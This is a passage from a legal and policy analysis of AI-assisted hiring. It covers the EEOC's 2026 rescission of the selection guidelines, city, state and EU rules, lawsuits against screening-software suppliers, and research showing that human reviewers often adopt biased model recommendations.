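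An employer can use content validity to justify written criteria for running a payroll if the job analysis includes the same task. The Guidelines did not accept this kind of evidence for broad traits such as leadership or common sense, and would not accept it for "cultural fit" either. An employer that wanted to rank people instead of setting a pass mark had to show that higher scores were likely to mean better performance.

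An employer using a prompted screener also needs evidence that the model applies the criteria correctly. If the prompt asks only for an overall verdict, there are no stated criteria to compare with the job, so the employer would need a study of outcomes, as it would for a trained model.

### Whether the Guidelines still stand

The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) confirms that the commission approved a final rule.

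The vote followed the Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of 9 June, which concluded that the Guidelines were unconstitutional. It argues mainly that almost every hiring requirement affects some group more than another, so employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race. On this view, disparate impact is only a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. The opinion would presume that employment practices are job-related and condemn only irrational or arbitrary ones. It would also make applicants prove that any alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account.

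Under that reading, an employer could probably defend the career-gap criterion without data, by arguing that recent practice keeps payroll skills fresh. The Guidelines would have required evidence that gaps predict worse work.

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* reports former agency leaders' objections that the DOJ opinion conflicts with decades of Supreme Court decisions and relies on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Scalia signed. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face liability because the opinion does not have the force of law. Zheliabovskii's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* (2026) explains that the opinion leaves Title VII unchanged and that private plaintiffs can still sue. Only Congress can repeal the statute, although courts may adopt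 the opinion's narrower reading of it.

Federal enforcement has changed much more. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC had already stopped pursuing disparate-impact claims, and the agency's plan of 4 June gives priority to intentional discrimination. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* reports that Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, criticised the plan and pointed to the growing use of AI hiring tools with "inherent biases". On 8 December the commission voted to stop collecting annual figures from large companies on workers' race and sex, which investigators had used to look for patterns of discrimination. Kotagal objected that erasing the data would make discrimination harder to prove without ending it, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026).

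The need for job-related criteria has outlasted the Guidelines, even in the government's own hiring. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) removed references to the Guidelines from its rules but still requires selection methods to rest on sound job analysis. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) argues that the question under Title VII is the same for any screening device: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" Burrows, a former EEOC chair, opposes the current policy, but that question applies equally to a learned weight and a written criterion. Validation studies remain useful evidence in a private lawsuit, whatever happens to the 34 items.

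### City, state and European rules

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses an automated hiring tool. The employer must publish impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and must notify candidates that it uses the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio and does not require testing for age or disability. The law covers machine learning and AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation, so it would normally cover a language model prompted to screen candidates.

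However, the city's rules apply only if the employer relies solely on the output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A company that weighs the output equally with several other factors may therefore not need an audit.

Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect on protected groups. The law also requires notice and bans the use of postcodes as a proxy for those groups. Its definition of AI expressly includes generative AI, so it covers prompted models. California's regulations, in force since October 2025, apply to computational systems that make or assist employment decisions, including both models trained on historical outcomes and prompted models. Employers there must keep the related records for four years, and courts can consider whether an employer tested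 for bias. A sensible record for a prompted screener would include each prompt and model version with the scores.

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, regardless of how they work. Their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system for human oversight. Employers that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and tell candidates it is being used. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a screening system can become its provider and take on a provider's heavier duties.

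The EU AI Act's rules on training data apply most clearly to models trained on past outcomes. Providers must examine the data for biases likely to lead to discrimination, which would include biased hiring labels. For systems developed without training a model, these rules apply only to the test data. It is unclear how this exception applies to a company that only writes prompts for a model someone else trained. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the duties for hiring systems until as late as 2 December 2027. Employers should check the current text of the Act before relying on the delay.

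### Lawsuits against suppliers

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleges that companies using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than 100 jobs because of his race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal court in California dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but allowed disparate-impact claims to continue. It accepted that a software supplier could be liable as the employers' agent if they had delegated rejecting candidates to it. In May 2025 the court let the age claim proceed on behalf of applicants nationwide aged 40 and over.

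Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. The agency argument depends on what the supplier does for employers, so it could apply as easily to a company that sells a prompted screener as to one that sells a trained ranker. The Office of Legal Counsel left age discrimination out of its opinion because a different statute governs age claims. Its argument against disparate impact under Title VII therefore does not directly affect the nationwide part of Mobley's case, which concerns age.

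In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold in California, alleging that it compiles information about candidates and scores them without the disclosures that consumer-reporting laws require. Those laws give people the right to see reports about themselves and dispute mistakes. The claim does not depend on whether the scores are biased, or on whether they come from learned weights or a prompt. If the suit succeeds, applicants could gain a way to find and correct individual errors that an audit of group averages would miss.

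### Human review as a safeguard

Several of these rules rely on a person to catch a model's mistakes. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 528 people to screen equally qualified White, Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates for 16 occupations, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. Without recommendations, or with unbiased ones, participants chose candidates from each group at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured one group, participants favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases.

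Some participants were influenced even though they thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant. Taking a test of unconscious associations before screening increased the selection of candidates who did not fit racial stereotypes about a job's status by 13%, but much of the recommendations' influence remained. The 90% figure is the upper end of the results, and the participants were not human-resources professionals. Still, they had shown no racial preference of their own, so the experiment is good evidence that fair-minded people can pass on a model's bias.

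For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters between September and December 2025 to learn how they saw their own role. Nearly all felt they made the decisions, but many described checking very little. One said she "almost blindly" moved forward to interview the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, yet she felt in control because she was responsible for the result. Another trusted her screening tool enough not to double-check whom it filtered out. A third gave hiring managers AI summaries of interviews and said people very rarely went back to the transcripts.

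AI also influenced the standard these recruiters applied. One used Google's Gemini to turn a conversation with a hiring manager into interview questions and scoring rubrics, with little editing afterwards. An employer may therefore believe that people wrote its explicit criteria when a language model chose most of them. A reviewer who checks candidates against those criteria will not notice what the model left out.

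More human discretion doesn't necessarily reduce bias. Some recruiters distrusted résumés that looked AI-written and relied instead on gut instinct and "vibe checks", which can bring back the prejudices that written criteria are meant to limit. One recruiter had not wanted to hire a woman whom a colleague knew, but reconsidered after ChatGPT shortlisted her. The applicant then did well in the assessments.

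Surati and colleagues contacted 560 people to find most of their participants, and those who agreed may not be typical. The interviews record what recruiters remember and believe, so they can't show how often recruiters missed errors. But the interviews and the experiment together give employers good reason not to count a final human click as a safeguard.

An employer could measure how many errors its reviewers catch by planting 50 applications with deliberately wrong scores among the ordinary ones. If reviewers correct only ten, they are catching about a fifth of errors of that kind. Reviewers should also score a random sample of applications before they see the model's scores. The sample must include people below the cut-off, because a recruiter who reads only the shortlist would never see them.
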